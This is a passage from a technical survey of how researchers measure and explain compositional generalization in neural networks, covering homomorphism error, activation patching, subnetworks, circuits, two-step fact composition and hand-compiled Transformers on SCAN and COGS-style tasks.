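That regularity has little to do with whether the network understands "twice". A network whose state for "twice" never changed would have zero error, even if that meant ignoring the verb. Because "twice" and "thrice" have separate operators, a network could also treat the two words as synonyms and still have no error for either. This measure could therefore miss the confusion between modifiers that *Adversarial Concept Search* reported on SCAN.

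Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) faced a similar problem in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*. They measure how much a phrase's state changes with the words around it, and find the way of grouping a sentence into phrases that minimizes these changes. An encoder that never mixed information between words would score as perfectly tree-like, because its phrase states would not change with context under any grouping. The researchers therefore compare the best grouping with the average over random ones. On two of three datasets, the corrected score correlated more closely with compositional generalization than in-distribution accuracy did.

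Noise can also raise the modifier error without affecting any rule. Suppose one command contains "jump twice" and another "jump foo twice". The word "foo" can change the state at "twice" but not the state at "jump", which comes before it. An operator that receives only the state for "jump" cannot predict this difference. If the commands used to measure the error contain noise words, some increase is almost inevitable.

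Averaging over tokens makes the sequence error less sensitive. If the state for "look then walk" is the average of three tokens' states, the operator receives the states for "look" and "walk" but not the one for "then". By the same argument as before, the error is a ninth of that missing state's unexplained variance. A disturbance to one word's state therefore counts less than half as much as it does in the modifier error, and even less in longer commands. This could explain why noise affects the sequence error less, but not why it has almost no effect.

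Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, found a related effect in pretrained language models. They tried to predict the states of 823,000 English phrases from the states of their two parts. Longer phrases were easier to predict when each phrase's state was an average over its tokens, but length had no consistent effect when it was the state of a single token. The prediction scores also mostly failed to match people's judgments of which phrases get their meaning from their parts and which, like "school of hard knocks", do not.

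### The missing scale

Homomorphism error depends on the size of the states. If every state in the example were a tenth as large, the error would fall from 2 to 0.02, even though the states would still be related in the same way. Transformers usually normalize their states before using them, so a change in size may have little effect on the output. In the noise experiment, the error rose by a factor of about six, which would have happened if all the states had simply become 2.45 times as large.

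Dividing the error by the variance of the combined states would remove the problem. In the example, that variance is 2.67, so the scaled error is 0.75 at any size. Other researchers divide by a baseline instead. The states of pretrained language models tend to point in similar directions, which makes almost any prediction look accurate, so Liu and Neubig divide the prediction's distance from the correct phrase by its distance from a random one. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides Andreas's error by the error that results from assigning attributes to images at random.

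An untrained network would be another useful baseline. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained linear probes to recover two underlying variables from networks with random weights. The probes were almost perfect once the states had about 100 numbers, fewer than in An and Du's networks. The researchers then measured how much of the states' variance the two variables explained. It was only about 20 percent in random networks, but nearly 100 percent in networks trained with strong *weight decay*, which penalizes large weights. This scaled measure distinguished the trained networks from the random ones when the probe did not.

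### Whether lower error causes better generalization

In the training experiment, An and Du added the modifier error to the quantity that training minimizes:

L = L_CE + λ · (average of HE_mod over the chosen layers)

L_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They applied the penalty to the second and fourth layers of four-layer networks, and compared these networks with ordinary ones that had the same random seed and noise level. The penalty lowered the modifier error (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴). It also lowered the sequence error (p = 0.001), which it did not target. Accuracy on the longer commands improved (p = 0.023).

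The p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gain, but it doesn't measure how large the gain is. Undoing all the damage from 15 noise words would add only about five points. Still, this result is better evidence than the correlation, because An and Du changed the training and kept the data the same. It shows that adding the penalty helped, but An and Du's conclusion that it helped by making the states more compositional is a further inference.

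The penalty's operator receives both the part and the modifier, so it could eventually reach zero error without any change in the network. But the operator starts out untrained, and while it is still wrong, changes in the network can also lower the penalty. For instance, if the operator's first outputs are close to zero, the penalty is roughly the squared length of the combined state, and shrinking the states will reduce it. Shrinking them would constrain the network in general, with no particular connection to "twice".

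General constraints such as weight decay can make hidden states considerably more orderly without improving generalization. In one comparison by Kutluozen and colleagues, weight decay raised the share of variance explained by the underlying variables from 78 to 99 percent, but networks trained without it recovered those variables just as well, including on out-of-distribution inputs.

An and Du used early stopping, so the penalty might also change how long a network trains. Early stopping had a large effect on COGS, so it could matter more here than the arrangement of the states.

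The most informative control would apply the same penalty but match each pair of parts with the wrong phrase. For example, the operator would have to predict the state for "look twice" from the states for "jump" and "twice". The wrong matches would be chosen at random and then kept fixed. This control would use the same computation and put similar pressure on the size of the states, but it would not reward the network for combining "jump" with "twice" by a rule. Each network should train for the same number of steps. If the shuffled penalty improved accuracy as much as the real one, composition would not be the reason for the gain. If only the real penalty helped, An and Du's explanation would be much more convincing.

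*A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) used a control of this kind for models that receive sentences with their grammatical structure marked. The extra symbols lengthen the input and give the model more computation, which might help by itself. The researchers therefore replaced the real structures with trivial ones that always group words from the left or always from the right. Models given the trivial structures were worse at predicting text and much worse on tests of syntax, so the benefit depended on real structure.

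One could also raise the error instead of lowering it. If homomorphism error matters for generalization, this should reduce accuracy. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a penalty that can work in both directions, encouraging or suppressing attention between grammatically related words depending on the sign of its weight, λ. An experiment that raises homomorphism error would need to scale it by the size of the hidden states, since otherwise a network could raise it just by enlarging them.

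The results might also depend on the value of λ. In *When Does Composition Compose?*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry study a similar measure of whether a network's internal operations match the structure of its task. They prove that compositional representations collapse when regularization falls below a critical strength. If An and Du's penalty works in the same way, accuracy should improve sharply at some value of λ. A gradual improvement would be equally consistent with the penalty acting as a general constraint.

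These experiments would take little compute, since An and Du's whole set took about 30 minutes on an Apple M1 chip. They would show whether training for regular states improves generalization on average. To find out whether an irregular state caused one trained network to fail on "jump twice", a researcher would have to replace that state and run the same network again.

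## Intervening on the network: subnetworks, edited states and circuits

Researchers can switch off a component of a trained network, such as an attention head, and measure which inputs the network now gets wrong. They can also erase one feature from a hidden state, such as a noun's grammatical role, while changing the rest of the state as little as possible. A third method, *activation patching*, runs the network on two inputs and copies a hidden state from one run into the other. Patching allows the most specific predictions, because a hypothesis about what a state contains implies a particular output when that state is copied into the other run.

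Suppose a network with attention, trained on SCAN, outputs a single JUMP for "jump twice", either because it does not apply "twice" to "jump" or because it stops too early. A researcher runs the network on "walk twice", which it gets right, and saves the encoder's hidden state at "twice". She then runs it on "jump twice", replacing the hidden state at "twice" with the saved one.

| Hypothesis | Output after the swap |
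|---|---|
| The state at "twice" records only the repetition, and the network fails to record it after "jump" | JUMP JUMP |
| The state at "twice" stores the whole phrase, verb included | WALK WALK |
| The network records the repetition after "jump", but the decoder stops too early | JUMP |

The experiment needs a control with familiar verbs. Copying the state at "thrice" from "walk thrice" into "look twice" should give LOOK LOOK LOOK if the state encodes only the number of repetitions. If the output stays LOOK LOOK, the decoder is getting the number from somewhere else, and an unchanged JUMP in the main experiment would not be evidence of early stopping.

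### Editing the words in a SCAN encoding

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, made edits of this kind in a recurrent network without attention, whose encoder passes a single state of 100 numbers to the decoder. The network got 98.47 percent of test commands right on a random split of SCAN.

The researchers tried to write each state as a sum of parts, one for each word:

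e(S) ≈ W Σ_t (f_t ⊗ r_t) + b

Here f_t is a vector for the word at position t, and r_t is a vector for its *role*, roughly its place in the command. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b convert the sum into a state of the right size. A second network learned the vectors and assigned each word a role. Soulos and colleagues then gave the approximate states to the original decoder and counted how often it still produced the correct output.

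| Roles | Correct outputs (%) |
|---|---|
| Learned, with blends of several roles allowed | 94.8 |
| Learned, one role per word | 92.4 |
| Defined by the neighbouring words | 44.0 |
| Defined by position from the left | 6.7 |
| The same role for every word | 4.5 |
| Defined by position in a tree | 4.3 |

When they rounded the blended roles to a single role without refitting the vectors, accuracy was 81.7 percent.

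These figures show that the approximation works as a whole, but not that each part does what its label suggests. To test the parts, Soulos and colleagues took the state for a command such as "jump opposite left", subtracted the part for "opposite" and added the part for "around" in the same role. By SCAN's rules, the output should change from LTURN LTURN JUMP to LTURN JUMP repeated four times. They report high accuracy even after long series of such replacements. In one example they made five replacements in a row, changing verbs, a direction, a number of repetitions and a way of turning, and the output was correct every time.

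This is good evidence that the encoder stores the words separately and that the decoder uses them. It doesn't show that the decoder has a general rule for "twice", because on a random split a decoder that looked up stored phrases could respond to the edits in the same way.

The learned roles may also help explain failures on SCAN's harder splits. Soulos and colleagues used them to write a procedure with 47 conditions that predicts the roles exactly for 98.7 percent of commands. Some of the conditions are very specific. For example, in the part of a command that follows "after", the first word gets a particular role if that part ends in "around right". A network would be unlikely to learn this condition if its training data never contained "around right". The researchers suggest that systematic generalization may require a simpler set of roles, but they analysed only a network that had succeeded.

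### Subnetworks for parts of a task

A network may represent the words separately in a hidden state but process them with the same weights. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) asked whether networks use different weights for different parts of a task. In one task, a network must pick the odd one out of four images. Three show one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth breaks this rule.

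After training the network, the researchers froze its weights and trained a *mask*, which keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. The mask had to keep as few weights as possible while solving a version of the task that depends only on whether one shape is inside the other. If the original network handles "inside" and "touching" separately, the remaining subnetwork should do better on images that depend on "inside" than on images that depend on "touching". Removing that subnetwork from the original network should reduce performance on "inside" more than on "touching". If the network has only learned what the complete pattern looks like, neither difference should appear.

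Lepori and colleagues found the predicted differences in many image and language networks, though not all. In one image task, the network seemed to have a small, separate subnetwork for "touching", while its method for determining the number of shapes was spread more widely. They also applied the same procedure to networks with random weights, and three of their results for trained networks did not differ significantly from the results for random ones. Training a mask can therefore produce apparent structure that the original training did not create.

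They leave open how such structure relates to compositional generalization. In an earlier study that they discuss, Csordás and others found that subnetworks for one part of SCAN often failed on other parts, but did not look for a subnetwork that performs a general "repeat" operation, which "jump twice" requires.

### A subnetwork that generalizes better than the whole

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used masks to look for a part of a network that generalizes even when the whole does not. They trained small Transformers from scratch, with three encoder and three decoder layers, either to translate English into Japanese or to produce logical forms. In the 80,000 training sentences, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The researchers then tested two new positions:

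- indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat"
- subjects, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup", the same kind of case that COGS tests

They trained a separate mask for each position and task and evaluated it on held-out sentences. The masks kept about 50 to 71 percent of the weights, depending on the layer. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

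| Task and network | In-distribution | Indirect objects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, whole network | 99.9 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Translation, subnetwork for indirect objects | 99.8 | 91.4 | – |
| Translation, subnetwork for subjects | 96.5 | – | 57.0 |
| Logical forms, whole network | 99.8 | 55.3 | 0.1 |
| Logical forms, subnetwork for indirect objects | 94.3 | 91.2 | – |
| Logical forms, subnetwork for subjects | 98.3 | – | 12.4 |

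The trained network evidently contains a subset of weights that performs much better than the full network. However, the mask's training data, unlike the network's, included sentences with the tested structure. With so many weights to select from, the mask may have learned part of the solution itself. Kumon and Yanaka cite earlier evidence that masks learn little by themselves, but the random networks in Lepori and colleagues' study are a reason for caution. The result for subjects in translation also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points.

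### Erasing syntax

Kumon and Yanaka next asked whether the subnetworks relied on syntax. They labelled the words of English sentences by phrase boundaries and by grammatical relations such as subject and object. They then used a method called LEACE to change the hidden states just enough that no linear probe could predict these labels better than a constant guess. They applied it to each layer in turn, passing the altered states on to the next.

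When the researchers erased the information about all phrase boundaries, the subnetworks' accuracy on the new sentences fell almost to zero. Erasing all the grammatical relations had the same effect on logical forms but a smaller one on translation. The subnetworks therefore depend on syntax. However, when the researchers erased only the information about prepositional phrases that modify indirect objects, the subnetwork for indirect objects lost some accuracy but still got many sentences right. They argue that a compositional method would have failed completely without this information, so the subnetwork must also use a method that is not compositional.

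That inference is plausible but not certain. A compositional network might treat "the girl in the room" like any other noun phrase and not need a feature specific to indirect objects. Erasing that feature could leave enough information about noun phrases in general. The comparison between tasks is also hard to interpret. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the networks relied more on syntax for logical forms than for translation, but the drop was smaller for logical forms, which would normally suggest the opposite.

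The experiments on subjects come closer to explaining a failure. Erasing the phrase boundaries of modified subjects lowered the subnetwork's accuracy almost as much as erasing all phrase boundaries, but erasing those of modified direct objects raised it considerably, especially for logical forms. The researchers conclude that the subnetwork was fitted too closely to modifiers in direct objects, which prevented it from doing better on subjects. Erasing a feature can easily lower accuracy just by damaging the states, but such damage is unlikely to raise it.

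LEACE caused a little damage. Kumon and Yanaka tested whether a probe could still translate individual content words from the encoder's states, a task that requires no syntax. Erasing phrase boundaries lowered the probe's accuracy from 90.1 to 88.8 percent for the whole network and from 88.0 to 81.2 percent for the subnetwork for subjects. These losses are far too small to explain a fall to almost zero, but they could contribute to the smaller effects.

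The researchers also repeated the analysis at different stages of training. In translation, the subnetwork's accuracy with syntax erased changed little after 200 epochs (passes through the training data), while the intact subnetwork kept improving until training ended at 500. They infer that the network learned its non-compositional method early and its syntactic method gradually. In a final experiment, they added training sentences in which relative clauses modified direct and indirect objects. The whole network's accuracy on prepositional phrases in indirect objects rose by about 40 percent, but only slightly when they erased the information about those phrases. The extra variety therefore seems to have helped by making the network rely more on syntax, and the more varied training data in Moisio and colleagues' experiments might work in a similar way.

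### A circuit, head by head

A mask shows which weights are enough for a task without showing what they compute. Tang and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, went further and described a *circuit*, a set of components that together carry out an identified computation. They trained a Transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers, each with eight attention heads, on 10,000 small puzzles. Every puzzle defines its own symbols and functions, so the network has to work out their meaning from the input. For example:

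- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- A S D = pink red
- Question: B S A

The function S reverses the order of its two arguments, so the answer is "red blue". The network solved 98 percent of 2,000 new puzzles. Each new puzzle could reuse individual definitions from training, but never the same complete set.

The researchers traced the computation backwards from the output. In the example, it works as follows:

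1. In the first encoder layer, a head connects each symbol in the definitions to its copy in the question and picks up its position there. A is third in the question, so the A in "A = red" gets the label "third".
2. In the second encoder layer, another head passes this label from A to "red".
3. In the same layer, two heads work on the example of the function. They connect "pink" to D and to S, and comparing the positions of D and S shows that "pink" comes from the third place in "A S D".
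4. In the first decoder layer, a head reads the function's output from left to right. At the first step it reaches "pink" and picks up the label "third".
5. In the second decoder layer, a head looks for the colour that has the label "third" from the question. It finds "red" and copies it to the output.

At the next step, the decoder reaches the second colour in the function's output, which comes from the first place, and produces "blue".

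Tang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of individual heads with their average values. Replacing the head in step 1 and another that does a similar job removed the position labels from the next head's output. When they replaced every encoder head except the two in step 3, the information about places in the function still reached the decoder. Replacing either of those two disrupted this information.

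The researchers also swapped the positions of A and B in the information that the head in step 1 passes on, and left everything else unchanged. As predicted, the head in step 5 then attended to "blue" instead of "red". But the swap did not fully control the network's answers, because several heads do similar work and the researchers had edited only one of the paths.

The experiment shows in unusual detail how a network can recombine parts by rule, but it reveals little about why networks fail. The network got 2 percent of the puzzles wrong, and Tang and colleagues did not trace those errors through the circuit. Long answers might be a place to start, since the head in step 5 reliably found only the first three colours, after which two other heads partly took over.

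### Why two known facts do not combine

The most complete causal account of a failure comes from research on questions that combine two facts. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model must combine the fact that the tower is in France with the fact that the capital of France is Paris. France is the *bridge entity* because it links the two facts. Language models often answer a separate question about each fact correctly but get the combined question wrong.

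Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in an eight-layer Transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. They taught it every fact on its own, but used only 95 percent of the facts in the two-step training questions. They then tested it on new combinations of both these facts and the remaining 5 percent. The table also includes a modified network, described below.

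| First fact used in two-step training | Second fact used in two-step training | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Rises late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

So the ordinary network fails whenever the *second* fact is one that it has encountered only singly.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the network represents the bridge entity differently depending on the first fact. They replaced the entity's hidden state at the fifth layer with a state for the same entity from another fact. In the Paris example, this would mean taking the state for France from a fact about the Louvre. The swap usually led to a wrong answer early in training but usually preserved the right one later, and this change coincided with the network's improvement on new combinations. Random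 noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the network does use the state.

Consistent states for the bridge entity thus help to explain the successes, but they can't explain the failures, where the lower layers also form the bridge entity correctly. Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to the upper layers. For a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. For a two-step question, the lower layers find France and the upper layers have to look up its capital, which they were not trained to do with a fact that appeared only on its own.

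Two repairs support this diagnosis. In one, the researchers continued training only the upper layers, using single facts presented as pairs of hidden states and no two-step questions. Accuracy on the failing combinations improved substantially. Since the lower layers did not change, this shows that the states they produced were already good enough. The improvement itself is not surprising, because the training was close to direct practice at the missing step.

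The other repair was the looped network in the table, whose upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. The network can therefore use what it learns about looking up a fact in the first pass during the second pass too. The same design worked less well with a Llama-style network on real facts in ordinary language, where accuracy in the two difficult conditions was 74 and 62 percent.

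Other experiments suggest that the explanation is incomplete. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that looped networks remained far from perfect, especially on out-of-distribution questions. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gave networks single facts in the position where the second step normally takes place. The networks still applied what they had learned to the new facts only when those facts also shared a representation with the ones used in two-step training.

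Researchers have also swapped states in networks that answer questions with longer chains of facts. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), replacing an intermediate entity's whole state with one for the same entity from a different context preserved the answer in more than 98 percent of ten-step questions. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes a network that, judged by accuracy alone, appeared to compose 60 steps. When the researchers replaced its hidden states one at a time, only those near the end of the question had much effect, because the network was guessing the answer from the last few relations.

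### Edits that create unnatural states

If an edit puts a network in a state that never normally occurs, the network's reaction may reveal little about how it normally works. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small language model had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons (single numbers inside the network's layers) to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had practically no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The values hardly varied between questions, so the drop came from the zeros themselves rather than from losing information about the capital.

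This objection applies more strongly to some of the experiments above than to others. Masks set large numbers of weights to zero, and LEACE can produce states that no sentence would produce. Zhang and colleagues swap in states that the network computed for the same entity, but in another context. Soulos and colleagues' edited states should closely resemble those the network would compute for the edited command, because their formula approximates the real states well.

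### Whether a circuit is the only one

Another objection is that several circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with networks so small that they could check every candidate. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of this network could perform the task perfectly on their own, and the researchers could interpret the same part in several ways. Two different algorithms passed every swap test, so passing them all does not guarantee that a proposed algorithm is the only possible one.

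Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, a pretrained language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers searched for one circuit and then for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit got every item right with all other connections set to zero.

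Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are at work in the normal network, but one of their results makes this less certain. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the network still contained 93 percent of the second circuit's connections but got only 46 percent right, no better than guessing between the two names. Either the few connections the circuits share are very important, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. If the second explanation is right, the search found a circuit in the network's weights that GPT-2 does not normally use to complete the sentence.

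Yavuz examined the same problem with states that the models had computed themselves. He gave three language models two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). While a model processed one of these questions, he replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the bridge entity, such as Simba, above the right answer. In 17 of those 28, either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons could produce the change. Such pairs of groups appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident, but Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

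Researchers have responded to non-uniqueness in different ways. Chen and colleagues still regard the circuits they find as causally relevant, but treat each as one realization among many. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position, that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or make it possible to control the network. They also consider stricter criteria for people who expect a single explanation, and requiring several kinds of evidence at once. Yavuz recommends comparing an edit with values from similar inputs as well as with random neurons, and reporting how small a group of neurons is enough.

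The pragmatic position is largely sufficient for explaining a failure. Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis concerns what the upper layers have learned to do, and it would still hold if different sets of heads could perform the same function. Uniqueness matters more if a developer wants to remove an ability by deleting a circuit, since another part of the network may be able to take over that circuit's function.

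### From small networks to language models

Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial data, but some causal evidence comes from pretrained models. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), many errors on two-step questions occur because a model identifies the bridge entity too late, when too few layers remain for the second step. Copying the state from a later layer back into an earlier one can correct the answer by giving the model more layers to work with. Li et al. (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, studied errors that become more common as written chains of reasoning get longer. Switching off a single attention head often restored the right answer, which suggests that the model had the information it needed but the head was suppressing it.

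*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) offers weaker evidence of the same kind. The researchers changed facts in three pretrained models and asked two-step questions about those facts. With three of the editing methods, the models answered 36 to 45 percent of the questions correctly when the state for the bridge mostly resembled the new entity, and 14 to 24 percent otherwise. This correlation connects individual errors to a particular state, but questions with a clearer bridge may simply have been easier.

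The two-step failure is the best explained so far, because researchers have located the fault, ruled out an alternative explanation and repaired the fault by changing only the layers they had identified as its source. The failure on modified subjects is partly explained by interference from information about direct objects, but even the best subnetwork for logical forms still gets almost nine out of ten of those sentences wrong. The causal evidence on SCAN and on Tang and colleagues' puzzles explains why networks succeed.

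None of these experiments made the swap on "jump twice". Soulos and colleagues' method would be a good starting point, since the original SCAN failure also occurred in recurrent networks without attention. A researcher could fit roles to a network trained on the "jump" split, take its state for "walk twice", and replace the part for "walk" with the part for "jump". If the decoder then produced JUMP JUMP, the fault would be in how the encoder combines the two words. If the output were still wrong, the researcher would have to examine the decoder or how the network encodes "jump" itself.

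## What theory and hand-built networks rule out

Interventions test what a trained network computes, but they can't show whether a network of the same design could do better. Researchers can test this by choosing the weights by hand instead of training them. If the resulting network does the task, networks of that design and size can represent a solution, so a trained one that fails must have failed to learn it. An unsuccessful attempt doesn't prove that no solution exists, because researchers may not have found the right weights.

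A trained network that succeeds at a task also proves that its architecture can do it, as the Transformers trained on 100 verbs did for the "jump" test. But ordinary Transformers still do badly on SCAN's original length split, so a hand-built network is more informative there.

### A SCAN parser in Transformer weights

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a programming language and a compiler that turns its programs into Transformer weights. A program consists of variables, attention heads that fetch variable values from other positions, and rules that update the variables. The compiler typically gives each possible value of a variable its own entry in the hidden state. Every layer has the same weights, so the network repeats one cycle of fetching and updating.

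Their program for SCAN first parses the command. It keeps a *stack*, a list to which it adds words one at a time. If the latest items on the stack match a grammar rule, the program replaces them with the symbol NT, which stands for a complete phrase, and records the rule. Otherwise it adds the next word. For "jump twice", this takes four layers:

| Layer | Action | Stack | Recorded rules | Remaining words |
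|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | empty | none | jump twice |
| 1 | Add a word | jump | none | twice |
| 2 | Apply a rule | NT | NT → jump | twice |
| 3 | Add a word | NT twice | NT → jump | none |
| 4 | Apply a rule | NT | NT → jump, NT → NT twice | none |

The program then applies the recorded rules to produce the output. The first rule gives JUMP and the second repeats it. Since the rule for "twice" contains NT rather than a particular verb, the program handles "jump" the same way as "walk".

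The compiled network gets every SCAN command right. To check whether the training data contains enough information to determine the program, Shaw and colleagues deleted every rule the program never uses on the training commands. The reduced program still scored 100 percent on the length and MCD splits. The check matters because they prove that rules unused in training leave some weights undetermined, even if training supervises every intermediate step.

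They then trained Transformers on the same splits, with 2 to 256 layers in the encoder and up to 256 in the decoder. All of them fitted the training data, but their test accuracy was between 1 and 13 percent, and adding layers didn't help. The compiled network has a similar architecture but no decoder. It is a single encoder that writes its whole output into spare positions.

The compiled network also needs up to 512 layers for the longest commands, so it doesn't prove that the small Transformers in most SCAN experiments could represent a full solution. But Shaw and colleagues think more compact programs probably exist.

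### Why training can miss a solution

To study the gap between what a network can represent and what it learns, Shaw and colleagues used *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They wrote programs that solve it in different ways and trained networks on the programs' intermediate steps, using strings of at most 20 digits. For simplicity, they trained only the part of each layer that updates the variables and compiled the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent; guessing would get about 50.

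| Training signal | More than 20 digits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of a program that updates the answer digit by digit, relative positions | 100 | 100 |
| Steps of the same method, absolute positions | 52 | 51 |
| Steps of a program that counts the ones | 78 | 50 |
| Answers only, best of eight networks | 65 | 52 |

The counting program fails on strings with more than 20 ones because it needs a separate rule for each total, and the training data has no higher totals. Networks trained only on answers failed in much the same way. The digit-by-digit program has 7 rules, compared with 31 for counting, but it needs many layers, while counting needs one. Training therefore seems to favour solutions with few layers over solutions with few rules. Shaw and colleagues suspect that the same preference prevents networks from learning the SCAN parser, but the SCAN experiments don't test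 this directly.

### A program that predicts errors

A hand-written program can also suggest which mistakes a trained network will make. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) presents one for the version of ReCOGS that keeps position-based variable numbers. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer. Bruns ran the program in an interpreter and could not yet say how many layers or attention heads it would need.

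The program compares each sentence with 19 fixed patterns, such as a noun followed by a verb and another noun. It has no rule for building larger noun phrases from smaller ones. Instead, when it looks for the participants in an event, it ignores any noun that follows a preposition. It scored 100 percent on 20 of the 21 generalization cases, including both depth cases. On the remaining case, subjects with a modifier, it scored 92.2 percent, while trained Transformers averaged 19.7 percent.

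The program scores high on ReCOGS without ever building a tree, so a high score is not evidence that a network represents sentences as trees. Its perfect scores on lexical cases are less informative, because Bruns supplied the possible parts of speech for every word.

Bruns then considered the program without the rule about prepositions. In "The friend in the room broke a cup", it would label "room" as the agent, because that is the noun closest to the verb. Bruns checked ten trained Transformers for this mistake, using sentences with one verb and a modified agent before it. In 767 outputs, exactly one part of the logical form was wrong. That part was the agent in 765 of these, and in 740 the network's output had the noun closest to the verb as the agent.

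The same reasoning predicts errors on sentences with modified recipients, such as "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". Transformers trained on sentences with modifiers on the thing given, but not on the recipient, averaged 13 percent accuracy on such sentences. Adding these sentences to the training data did not significantly improve accuracy on modified subjects, so what the networks learned about recipients did not transfer to subjects.

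These predictions are specific and could easily have failed. However, they do not cover outputs with several errors, which Bruns says are common. They also do not settle whether the networks fail to represent the modified subject as a phrase or only pick the wrong noun from it.

### The coverage principle

The constructions show that a solution exists. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how far a learner can get by one particular method, replacing one piece of an input with another that has behaved identically. Their main example is a two-step task:

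t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The learner receives three tokens and must predict t. It never observes the intermediate value b = f₁(x₁, x₂), which plays the same role as the bridge entity in two-step questions.

Two fragments, such as two choices of (x₁, x₂), count as interchangeable if they have occurred with the same remaining input at least k times and have given the same output every time. The *coverage* of a training set is its own inputs plus every input the learner can reach from them by swapping interchangeable fragments.

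Suppose that the training data contains only the four outputs in this table:

| x₁ x₂ | x₃ = P | x₃ = Q | x₃ = R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | red | blue | ? |
| C D | red | ? | ? |
| E F | green | ? | ? |

If k is 1, A B and C D are interchangeable because they agree on P, so the learner can infer that C D Q gives blue. It can't infer anything about inputs with R. It also can't infer anything about E F Q, because E F and A B disagree on P. If k is 2, the learner can't even infer the output of C D Q, because A B and C D agree only on P. Requiring more agreements protects the learner from being misled when two fragments with different values of b happen to give the same output once.

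According to the coverage principle, a learner that relies only on such swaps has no basis for predicting outputs outside the coverage. This is nearly true by definition. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the version published at ICLR, defines pattern matching as generalization within the coverage. It leaves room for networks to generalize further by other means, such as using one operation in several places.

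The formal definition applies only to inputs of fixed length with a single output token, but treating a whole action sequence as one output extends it to SCAN. "Jump" and "walk" then never give the same output in the same context, so they aren't interchangeable, and swapping verbs can't lead from "walk twice" to "jump twice". Adding verbs with their own actions wouldn't change this. Yet Transformers trained on enough verbs do get "jump twice" right, so they must be using something other than such swaps.

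### Why two steps need so much data

With n tokens, there are n² possible pairs (x₁, x₂). A pair that never occurs in training can't become interchangeable with any other, so the number of training examples has to grow at least as fast as n².

If k is greater than 1, the requirement grows faster. Assume that about n pairs share each value of b, and that the training set contains N of the n³ possible inputs. The argument runs as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

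1. A given input is in the training set with probability p = N/n³.
2. Two pairs with the same b both occur with a given x₃ with probability p². They share at least k of the n values of x₃ with probability of about (np²)^k.
3. Each pair needs at least one partner among the n pairs in its group, so n(np²)^k must be about 1.
4. Solving for N gives N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k increases. Chang and colleagues prove that this much data is enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that a smaller training set fails on some tasks when k is 2 or more.

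They tested the theory on Transformers trained from scratch, with random tables for f₁ and f₂ so the networks couldn't use any other regularity. With 50 tokens, 5,000 examples were enough to cover all the in-distribution test items for k = 1, but the networks reached near-perfect accuracy only at around 20,000. The networks improved much sooner during training on items with more shared contexts.

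Accuracy stayed at chance on items outside the coverage. This is weak evidence for the theory, because those items depend on entries in a random table that could not be inferred from the training data, so no learner could have done better. The differences between covered items are more informative.

The required amount of data grew with an exponent of 2.13 for a Transformer with 68 million weights, 2.26 for one with 96 million and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion, so making the network more than twenty times larger didn't slow the growth. The exponent for Mamba, a different architecture, was 2.00. These results are consistent with the theory, but they don't test it very precisely, because token set sizes ranged only from 50 to 200 and any exponent from 2 to just under 2.5 would be consistent with it.

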